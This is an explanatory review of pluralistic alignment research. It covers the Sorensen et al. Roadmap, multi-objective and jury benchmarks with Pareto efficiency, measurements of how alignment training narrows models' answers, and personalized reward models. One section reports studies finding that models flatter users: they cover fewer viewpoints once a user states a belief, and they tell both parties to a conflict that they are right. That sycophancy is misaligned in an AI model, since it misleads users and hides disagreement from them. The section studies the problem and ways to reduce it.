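# Pluralistic Alignment and Preference Aggregation: The Sorensen et al. Roadmap, Personalized Reward Models and Pareto Efficiency

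## The 2024 Roadmap and the averaged reward it argues against

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that deals with disagreement between people. Alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Those values differ among the millions of people who use a language model, but much alignment research has assumed, for simplicity, that they are the same for everyone.

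Researchers who drop the assumption face the problem of preference aggregation, which is how to make one choice from many conflicting preferences. Economists and voting theorists have studied this problem for much longer, and a common test in their literature is Pareto efficiency. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. The same definition can be applied to objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, instead of people. An option is *Pareto-efficient* if no other available option is a Pareto improvement on it.

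Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in February 2024 and then at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic and three kinds of benchmark to test for it. It also criticizes the way developers usually train models on human judgments.

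### How one reward comes to stand for everybody

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has a language model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The developer pools many thousands of these comparisons from many raters and uses them to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer then trains the language model further to write answers that get high numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

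Raters give choices and the reward model gives numbers, so something has to connect the two. That is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when they differ by 1, and about 88% when they differ by 2. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

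This formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The data and the fit are the same whether 60 people firmly believe in A and 40 firmly believe in B, or all 100 share a mild preference for A and would each pick it six times out of ten. Because the formula gives each answer a single reward, it describes the second case and treats the 40 choices of B as random variation around a shared preference. This is the sense in which RLHF treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues describe it as an implicit assumption that models should fit the "average" human preference, and they want researchers to treat the variation as signal instead.

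The last round of training makes the problem worse. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the language model that does best gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before this round. Suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the finished model would give A 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. But developers commonly set the penalty far lower, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so the model would give A 98% of the time.

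*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, extends the criticism beyond RLHF to direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It also extends the criticism to data, since researchers have built most language datasets to keep disagreement between raters low.

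### Why anyone would want pluralism

Some of Sorensen and colleagues' reasons are practical. Users want to customize models, and a developer has to know which values users can steer a model toward before offering that. People use general-purpose models for many kinds of tasks, so a buyer learns little about a model's strengths and weaknesses from a single averaged score. Modeling how preferences vary might also make it easier to trace a decision back to the people whose preferences drove it.

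The paper also gives political reasons for pluralism. Many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake, and the paper cites Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls on this point. Exposure to diverse ideas also improves deliberation, and unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

In the dissertation, Sorensen also argues on philosophical grounds that assuming uniform values means siding with *value monism*, the view that there is one objective that is safe to maximize. *Value pluralists* hold that there are many values and that no common measure reduces them to one. The pluralist claim is much stronger than the practical reasons need, since those hold as long as people differ. It also fits awkwardly with the paper's own benchmarks, two of which depend on reducing several values to a single number.

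In the 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues explicitly leave open whose values a model should follow, but they want developers to be clear about the choice.

### Three definitions and one question about streets

A single example helps distinguish the definitions. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their hypothetical case, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

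**Overton pluralism.** Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it. *Reasonable* is a weaker standard, which an answer meets if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its *Overton window*, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

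A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output presents every answer in that window and none from outside it. Asked about car-free streets, it would write one longer answer that presents broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since turned the definition into a coverage score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that it is hard to decide which answers belong in the window of reasonable answers. It suggests surveying people, grouping their answers into clusters, and keeping the clusters with some minimum of support. In the street example, a minimum of 15% keeps all three positions, while a minimum of 25% silently removes the one in five who want no change. Expert panels could judge reasonableness instead, but would be difficult to scale. A badly drawn window leads to false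 balance, in which a model presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one. The definition allows this because popular support is enough to make an answer reasonable, even without any evidence. A claim that a quarter of the public believes against strong but inconclusive evidence therefore counts as reasonable unless someone filters it out. As a remedy, the paper suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though it notes that language models struggle to do so.

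It is less clear whether ordinary training already pushes models this way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports the view that Overton pluralism is compatible with existing alignment methods because longer conversational answers typically contain a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues were more doubtful, because raters would have to like such answers and people tend to favor assertive ones.

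In **steerable pluralism**, the user or developer names an attribute, and the model's answer must faithfully reflect it, by being consistent with it or following from it. Attributes can be values, philosophical or political schools, or groups of people with a shared culture. If a steerable model is asked about car-free streets and told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it reasons from that priority throughout and need not mention other positions.

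The motive for making models steerable is that many reflect particular perspectives by default. The Roadmap cites studies that found a frequent skew toward male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. A model that cannot be steered away from its default perspective is of little use to people who do not share it.

Sorensen et al. acknowledge two difficulties with the definition. Developers must decide which attributes to allow, and beyond obvious exclusions such as hate speech, that decision is as subjective as where the Overton window ends. Broad attributes also invite stereotypes. "Answer as an elderly resident would" has no single faithful answer, because elderly residents disagree about streets too. Wu and Bodhwani make this point more strongly. If a model's answers change when a prompt mentions a group, the model is responding to the label, but the change may be a caricature.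 They recommend including questions on which the groups barely differ in reality, because a model whose answers diverge on those questions is inventing differences.

**Distributional pluralism.** A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give each answer to a prompt. Over a thousand runs of the street question, it would recommend broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions about 300 times and no change about 200 times. Someone who asks once would get one of these answers by chance, which would be odd behavior in an adviser. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* does not recommend it for settings such as customer support. The intended uses are ones like simulating a population or trying out a survey before paying for the real one.

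The first difficulty they concede is choosing the population. The choice is obvious for a survey of one country, but nobody can say who the target population is for a general chatbot, and there may be no data on answer frequencies for many open-ended questions. The second is that a model that matches frequencies will often repeat common opinions, including harmful ones. Restricting the output to reasonable answers would help, but someone would again have to decide what is reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that structural inequalities shape the distribution of opinion, and that opinions shift over time and between contexts. A model that copies a survey faithfully may therefore reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral.

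Sorensen and colleagues expected ordinary alignment training to damage this kind of pluralism in particular, and they report a first experiment that supports this. Their theoretical argument is that learning to predict text, which comes before any human feedback, encourages a language model to produce each continuation about as often as people wrote it, but alignment training does not.

They also warn that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and they name Overton and distributional pluralism as a pair that may conflict. For the street question, an Overton-pluralistic model puts all three positions into every answer, whereas a distributional one must give single positions because each person in the example holds only one. A model cannot do both for the same bare prompt, but it could lay out the options by default and give a single view when asked to play a survey respondent.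 Wu and Bodhwani note that some systems do pursue more than one of the goals, including Modular Pluralism (2024), in which a main model works with a pool of smaller models, each trained on the texts of a different community. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that even diverse output may reach the user flattened into one voice if the interface is not designed for it.

### Three kinds of benchmark

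Most benchmarks give a model one score for one objective. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark pluralistic if it has more than one objective and measures each separately.

The simplest of their three classes is the *multi-objective benchmark*. It has a set of objectives $o_1, \dots, o_n$, each of which assigns a number to a model. Model $M_1$ is a Pareto improvement on model $M_2$ if

$$o_i(M_1) \ge o_i(M_2) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad o_j(M_1) > o_j(M_2) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

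The top of the leaderboard is then the set of models that no other model is a Pareto improvement on. Suppose one model scores 70 for helpfulness and 80 for harmlessness, another scores 70 and 75, and a third scores 85 and 60. The 70/80 model is a Pareto improvement on the 70/75 model. Neither the 70/80 model nor the 85/60 model is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both stay at the top.

With many objectives, many models can be on the Pareto frontier. Someone who needs a ranking can then apply what the Roadmap calls a *commensurating function*, a rule that combines all the scores into one number. Equal weighting puts the 70/80 model ahead, by 75 to 72.5. If helpfulness gets four fifths of the weight, the 85/60 model wins by 80 to 72. The Roadmap accepts such functions as long as the benchmark also reports every separate score, so that anyone who dislikes the weights can choose others.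 It objects to unstated trade-offs, which arise from the mix of training data or from vague human preferences.

A *trade-off steerable benchmark* tests whether one model can move between weightings after training. For each commensurating function $f$ in some set, the tester steers the model toward $f$, and the steered model should score at least as well on $f$ as it does when steered toward any other function in the set. This is a weak definition of steerability because a model that ignores all steering passes, since its score on $f$ is the same wherever it is steered. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" proposes adding up each steered model's score on its own function, which favors models that do move. Even so, an immovable model that scores 80 on each of two objectives gets a total of 160, while a responsive one that scores 75 on whichever objective the tester asks for gets 150. The sum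 mixes quality with steerability, so on its own it does not show which of the two produced a high total.

This class of benchmarks also assumes that values can be traded off against each other. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many value pluralists reject this assumption, and that these benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view.

The *jury-pluralistic benchmark* measures how well answers satisfy people rather than objectives. The tester picks a jury, which may be a representative sample or may deliberately favor people who tend to be overlooked. Each juror assigns a utility to each answer, and a *welfare function* combines the utilities into one number, such as their average or the utility of the worst-off juror. Since nobody can ask every juror about every answer, a developer may train a personalized reward model for each juror. The Roadmap predicts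 that this will take a great deal of data. It also notes that one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and that some welfare functions let a majority tyrannize everyone else.

Multi-objective and trade-off steerable benchmarks compare scores on objectives, while jury-pluralistic benchmarks compare people's utilities. This difference matters for claims about Pareto efficiency because the paper defines a Pareto improvement only over objectives, and an objective can itself be an average over people. For example, an update that raises a model's average helpfulness rating from 70 to 75 without changing its harmlessness is a Pareto improvement under that definition. But if wheelchair users among the raters find the new answers about streets much worse, the update is not a Pareto improvement when each person's utility is compared.

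Wojtowicz et al. (2026) also start from a concern with people. AI systems increasingly take actions that affect several people at once, some of whom will disagree about what the system should do. Alignment then becomes a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

### What later work has added

The 2024 definitions describe how a model should handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani argued in October 2026 that anyone claiming pluralism must also state whose judgments define success, and they made this the second layer of their taxonomy. Those judgments may come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup, and each of these can be combined with any of the three kinds of pluralism.

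A constructed example shows why the reference matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes and in the second 20% do, so half of the whole population says yes. A model that reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second, still predicts 50% for the whole population. Comparing its prediction with the overall figure would show no error, while checking each group would show that it is off by 60 percentage points in both.

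Sorting the literature this way also shows a gap in work on Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works, of which 29 stated both a kind of pluralism and an observed group of people to check it against. Some of the 29 counted more than once, giving 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton. None of those 4 examined whether the window of reasonable answers differs between countries or between groups. The counts describe only one collection, but the question is important because Overton pluralism depends heavily on who decides which answers are reasonable.

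The two frameworks treat personalization differently. Sorensen and colleagues call customization an important application of steerable pluralism, and the methods they list for it include some that learn a representation of each user. Wu and Bodhwani treat modeling individuals as a related but separate field. They argue that accurately predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population, and that a system can match the population and still give a particular user an unsuitable answer. This seems right as a point about evidence, and it applies directly to personalized reward models, which are usually tested on how well they predict individual choices. Wu and Bodhwani draw a similar distinction for welfare, since making the worst-served group better off can be a good aim but need not preserve the range of views that people hold.

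Wu and Bodhwani's last concern is that tests that only match a model's responses to human data cannot show whether users can find other views, steer the model predictably, or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. For studies of these questions, they refer to *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research*, which Elinor Poole-Dayan, Jillian Fisher and colleagues released in July 2026. Fisher and Mitchell Gordon, another co-author, also worked on the 2024 paper.

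## Measurements: do models' answers reflect human disagreement?

Researchers usually study this by asking people and a model the same questions. For distributional pluralism, they compare how often each answer comes up. For Overton pluralism, they check how many of the views people hold appear in a single response. Either comparison can show that a model leaves out a view or gives it too much weight, but not that the model ought to match people. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match the frequency of people's answers without capturing the reasons behind them.

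### Before and after alignment training

The Roadmap includes an early test of this kind, on models now several generations old. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after alignment training. They used 741 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and the 120 questions of the Machine Personality Inventory, which ask how well statements such as "Make friends easily" describe the respondent. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model would produce each answer letter next, averaged over five prompts.

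They measured the gap between people and models with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ gives the human share for each answer, $Q$ gives the model's probabilities, and $M$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Using another base multiplies every distance by the same factor.

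Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that answers A 98% of the time is at a distance of 0.43 from this human split. A model that chooses each answer half the time is at a distance of only 0.09, even though it favors neither answer. So this measure heavily penalizes a model that favors the majority's answer but gives it far too often.

Alignment training increased the distance in every comparison on the opinion surveys. The table gives some of the results and a check in which the researchers randomly shuffled the answer labels.

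| Model and human reference | Before | After | Before, shuffled | After, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, US survey answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B, US survey answers | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, US survey answers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3, personality inventory | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

For scale, Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart. Even the best base model was further from Americans than Japanese people were.

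Randomly shuffling a model's probabilities among the answers preserves *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, but destroys any knowledge of which answers people prefer. The gap between scores before and after alignment is about as large with shuffling as without (0.15 against 0.13 for Llama 2, and 0.16 both times for Gemma), so most of the damage looks like overconfidence. Entropy averaged 0.99 for American respondents, while Llama 2 7B's fell from 1.20 before alignment to 0.61 after, so its answers started out more evenly spread than people's and ended up much less so. But shuffling worsened the aligned models' scores by about as much as the base models', which suggests that alignment had not erased their knowledge of what Americans think.

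The one exception, GPT-3 on the personality inventory, is weak. The base model scored worse with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so there was little resemblance to human answers for alignment to reduce. Sorensen and colleagues also could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models they compared were the same model before and after alignment.

A bigger limitation is the format. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* argues that researchers have shown the loss of diversity mainly on multiple-choice questionnaires or with coarse summaries of free text, which miss much of the variety in how people express opinions. A model that puts 98% probability on one answer letter might still write a balanced essay. Wu and Bodhwani add that answer-letter probabilities, sampled answers and a model's own estimate of the percentages are three different quantities.

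### Several answers merged into one

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared several responses per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice.

Alignment reduced diversity as measured by a simple count of shared words. On the disputed questions, the average overlap between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the responses also became about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues suspected that a single chat response contained the useful content that had been spread across several base-model responses.

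To test this, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model response was and how much of its content the chat response covered. Content missing from the chat response tended to come from unhelpful base responses. GPT-4 also sorted responses to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base-model responses took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent from one sample to the next. They describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

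This is a good reply to the claim that alignment simply destroys diversity, but it doesn't refute the Roadmap's result. Lake and colleagues agree that distributional pluralism fell, and they did not test survey questions about subjective opinions, which they call a different notion of diversity. Alignment still makes models worse for simulating surveys. Lake and colleagues also tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and two English datasets.

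Lake and colleagues also did not compare the models with people. They checked whether the chat model kept what the base model had produced, so they would miss a view absent from both models. Covering "both" sides is a low bar for Overton pluralism when people hold five or six positions on a question.

### Restoring the spread of answers

If the survey results mostly reflect overconfidence, different training might fix them. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained base models on more than 40 data sources in which many outputs are acceptable, including individual people's survey answers, poems and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence describes the task, then lists example outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by assigning each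 possible output a probability that matches how often it occurs. As more examples appear, it does best by adjusting to them.

The Spectrum Tuning paper tested three model families on seven datasets kept out of training. It used Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, the square of the distance above, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the Roadmap's. On GlobalOpinionQA, the base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 0.094, the ordinary instruction-tuned version 0.270 and the Spectrum-tuned version 0.077. Across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1. Ordinary instruction tuning did worse than the base model in 20 of the 21, so the Roadmap's finding held up on newer models.

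These scores overstate how well the base models do, because the researchers considered only the valid answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% there, nearly as much as instruction-tuned ones.

On standard tests of general ability, spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and representing a range of answers may be fundamentally conflicting goals, in which case developers might need a separate model for each.

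### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism with human participants, whom Lake and colleagues' comparison lacked. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses data from 1,208 US participants, chosen to be representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of its 60 questions, 15 were political and 45 covered broader matters such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

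The votes determine what counts as a viewpoint. A clustering algorithm puts people together if they agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and chooses the number of clusters that separates them best. A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that cluster give it an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, the coverage of model $M$ is

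$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that } M\text{'s response covers}}{|W(x)|}$$

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it.

The clustering found six viewpoints on whether to tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Suppose a response represents only the people who want stricter laws, about 61% of participants, and those with one mixed position, about 5%. Its unweighted coverage is 2 out of 6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.66. The unweighted score counts the 5% group as much as the 61% group. It is also fragile, because about 60 people answered each question on average, so a 5% viewpoint would rest on about three people's ratings.

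The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, with DeepSeek V3 at the top. Most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight models covered it raised the score to 0.687. Other models therefore covered about half of what a typical model missed, but nearly a third of the viewpoints were missed by all eight.

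On the weighted score, a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so they were not simply siding with the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may agree on the issue but disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. If so, part of the shortfall reflects how people rate responses rather than which views the responses contain. Another limitation, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), is that studies of coverage do not discuss which specific topics fall outside a model's window or what the omissions imply.

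The models' rankings changed with the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the other 45. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and the best weighted score on the rest. In an earlier pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first overall. It seems unwise to call any of these models the most pluralistic without saying which questions were used.

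### Later scores and training for coverage

The eight models are old, and new human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and left the other seven in place. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores in their table gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Some reshuffling is inevitable because the human scores are close together, but the predicted ratings are better suited to spotting large differences than to ranking similar models.

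*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports automated scores for newer models on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When prompted to give multiple perspectives, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.337. Both scores are still far below 1, and they can't be used to establish progress since 2025 because the judge and prompts have changed.

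Fu and colleagues mainly aimed to train small models to cover more views without being prompted to. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response gets up to 1.5 points for covering a list of reference perspectives, up to 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. A similarity model matches the response's perspectives to the references one to one, so one vague sentence cannot count as covering several references.

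Without the small reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer during training as the model padded them to pick up more matches, and coverage was no better than with it. Making the distinctness reward as large as the coverage reward substantially reduced coverage.

Training raised Qwen3-8B to 0.428 on the adjusted OvertonBench, slightly below GPT-5.4. On Fu and colleagues' own test set, the trained model passed an automated check for the reference perspectives 78.1% of the time, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4. But those perspectives come from the same dataset as the training data, and a language model generated them before human annotators reviewed them. The trained model may partly have learned what that dataset's perspectives look like. This is a good reason to trust OvertonBench more, since it was built from participants' own views.

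A model can also inflate its coverage by listing more views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting *validity* alongside coverage, which is the share of views in a response that people hold or consider defensible. Even if every view is valid, wider coverage may not be a Pareto improvement, because some readers want a short answer.

### When the user states a belief first

OvertonBench participants rated responses to neutral questions, but in real conversations people often reveal what they think. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested how revealing a belief affects a model's response. Their framework, PLURALEVAL, breaks comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims, merges the duplicates and checks how many of the claims a model's response covers. Coverage systematically fell when the prompt revealed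 the user's belief. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

The paper's peer reviewers liked it but raised fair objections. One noted that a claim made in a handful of comments counts about as much as a very popular one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The area chair wanted evidence that people perceive higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. Reddit's skew matters less for the sycophancy result than for the absolute scores, because the sycophancy result compares responses with and without the user's belief in the prompt.

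*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why this is a problem for pluralism as well as for accuracy. A model may present every reasonable view when tested across a population and still agree with each user in conversation. Users with minority views would then see little besides their own opinions. A good OvertonScore on neutral prompts may therefore overstate how much disagreement users encounter.

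Training can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method lowered sycophancy on four datasets. One contains posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, and the method wrongly cleared the poster less often than the alternatives did. When both sides of the same conflict told their story, it was also the least likely to tell both that they were right.

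### Accurate totals and wrong groups

A single distance can hide errors even when the human data are good. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group in which 70% choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the probability, so the error looks small, but the model omits the answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance.

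Errors can also cancel out between groups. If $w_g$ is the share of the population in group $g$, the population's answers are a weighted average of the groups' answers:

$$P(y \mid x)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y \mid x,g)$$

Many sets of group answers give the same average, so the model in Wu and Bodhwani's two-group example can match the total exactly while reversing both groups' answers. Its Jensen-Shannon distance from the whole population is 0, a perfect score on a test that uses national totals, as the Roadmap's did.

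Checking each group separately would catch this, but it takes a lot of data. A national survey of 1,200 people, divided by four age bands, two genders and five religions, leaves an average of 30 people per group. With 30 people, a result of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so sampling error can easily hide a real difference between two groups.

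## Experiments: reward models fitted to individual people

Developers can model each person's preferences instead of dividing people into groups. A personalized reward model takes a person, a prompt and an answer as input, and predicts how much that person would like the answer. Training one from scratch would typically take thousands of comparisons per person, so researchers look for ways to reuse what they learn from one person for the next.

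### Shared features and personal weights

The most common design assumes that everyone judges answers by the same few features, and that people differ only in how much each feature matters to them. Person $i$'s reward is then

$$r_i(x,y)=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the answer's score on feature $k$ and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on it. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula as before, except that each person has their own reward.

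Suppose the two features are detail and caution. Answer A scores (0.9, 0.2) and answer B scores (0.3, 0.8). A user with weights (1, 0) cares only about detail, so A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.3. A user with weights (0, 1) cares only about caution, so A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.8. If a developer averages their weights to (0.5, 0.5), both answers score 0.55, even though neither user considers them equally good. The size of the weights also determines how consistently a person chooses. The formula predicts that the first user picks A about 65% of the time with weights (1, 0) and about 95% of the time with (5, 0).

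*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called PReF. The researchers first have many people compare the same pairs of answers, then fit the features and each person's weights together. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so a few comparisons are enough.

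The developer learns more about a new user from some comparisons than from others. Asking about A and B repeatedly only reveals how much more the user values detail than caution. To learn whether they value caution at all, the developer needs a pair that differs mainly in caution. PReF therefore looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. With this rule, 15 comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

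The learned features don't come with names. GPT-4 labeled some of them, for example as "Informal vs. Formal", but many combinations of features and weights make identical predictions, so the weights don't directly show what a user values.

A weighted sum is also bad at representing a preference for a middle level of an attribute. Someone may like medium-length answers, but a weight on length can only favor longer answers or shorter ones. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses target levels instead. A language model scores each candidate answer on attributes such as verbosity or, for moral questions, fairness and loyalty. The system then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's targets.

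### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar and colleagues introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL) in 2024. Its encoder network reads some of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers that represents the user's tastes. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input and learns how tastes and answers interact, without assuming a weighted sum.

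*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) points out several limitations of VPL. Its developers must know which comparisons came from the same rater. Its encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons, so every new user must supply exactly that many. VPL is also prone to *posterior collapse*, in which $z$ stops carrying information about the user and everyone ends up with the same reward.

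Kalra and colleagues' method, P3L, can learn from anonymous comparisons. It represents each comparison as the difference between the preferred option and the rejected one, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's choices then set the weights on those directions. They tested it on simulated control tasks such as highway driving, so it is unclear how well it would work for language models.

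### How much personalization helps

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could estimate their weights. They then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them, and preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging, especially since the features came from users simulated by a language model. But the alternative was always the default answer, so some of the gain may come from changes that almost anyone would like. Showing volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would help to separate the effect of these changes from that of personalization.

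Improvements are smaller when the task is to predict choices in existing datasets of human preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, VRF, with several others. PAL represents a user as a point in a space of preferences and favors answers near that point. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and VRF both use weighted features, but VRF represents each user as a probability distribution, which is wide when the user has made few comparisons or inconsistent ones. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

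| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | TL;DR (people comparing summaries) | PRISM (people comparing chatbot answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

On PRISM, which covers people from many countries, the best personalized model beats the shared one by only 1.7 percentage points, and two of the other three do slightly worse than the shared one. VRF's advantage is much larger with simulated users. It's hard to know how close 62% is to the best possible score, because people don't always make the same choice twice.

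VRF's predicted probabilities are also better calibrated. On PRISM, they were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the shared model.

The methods rank differently from paper to paper. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, PReF scored 85% after 20 comparisons, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues found the reverse order for users who were not in the training data, with PAL at 89.3%, VPL at 86.9% and PReF at 81.1%. In both papers, the researchers' own method scored highest.

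### Do users have to differ?

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) also notes that the evidence is mixed, citing a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which unpersonalized models often did as well or better. Kang asks when a system can learn personal preferences efficiently, and measures success by *regret*, the reward that users lose when the system's top answer is not their best one. Ideally, total regret stops growing once the system has learned everyone's best answers.

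According to Kang's theorems, this happens if users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change someone's best answer. Otherwise, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learning method in a broad class.

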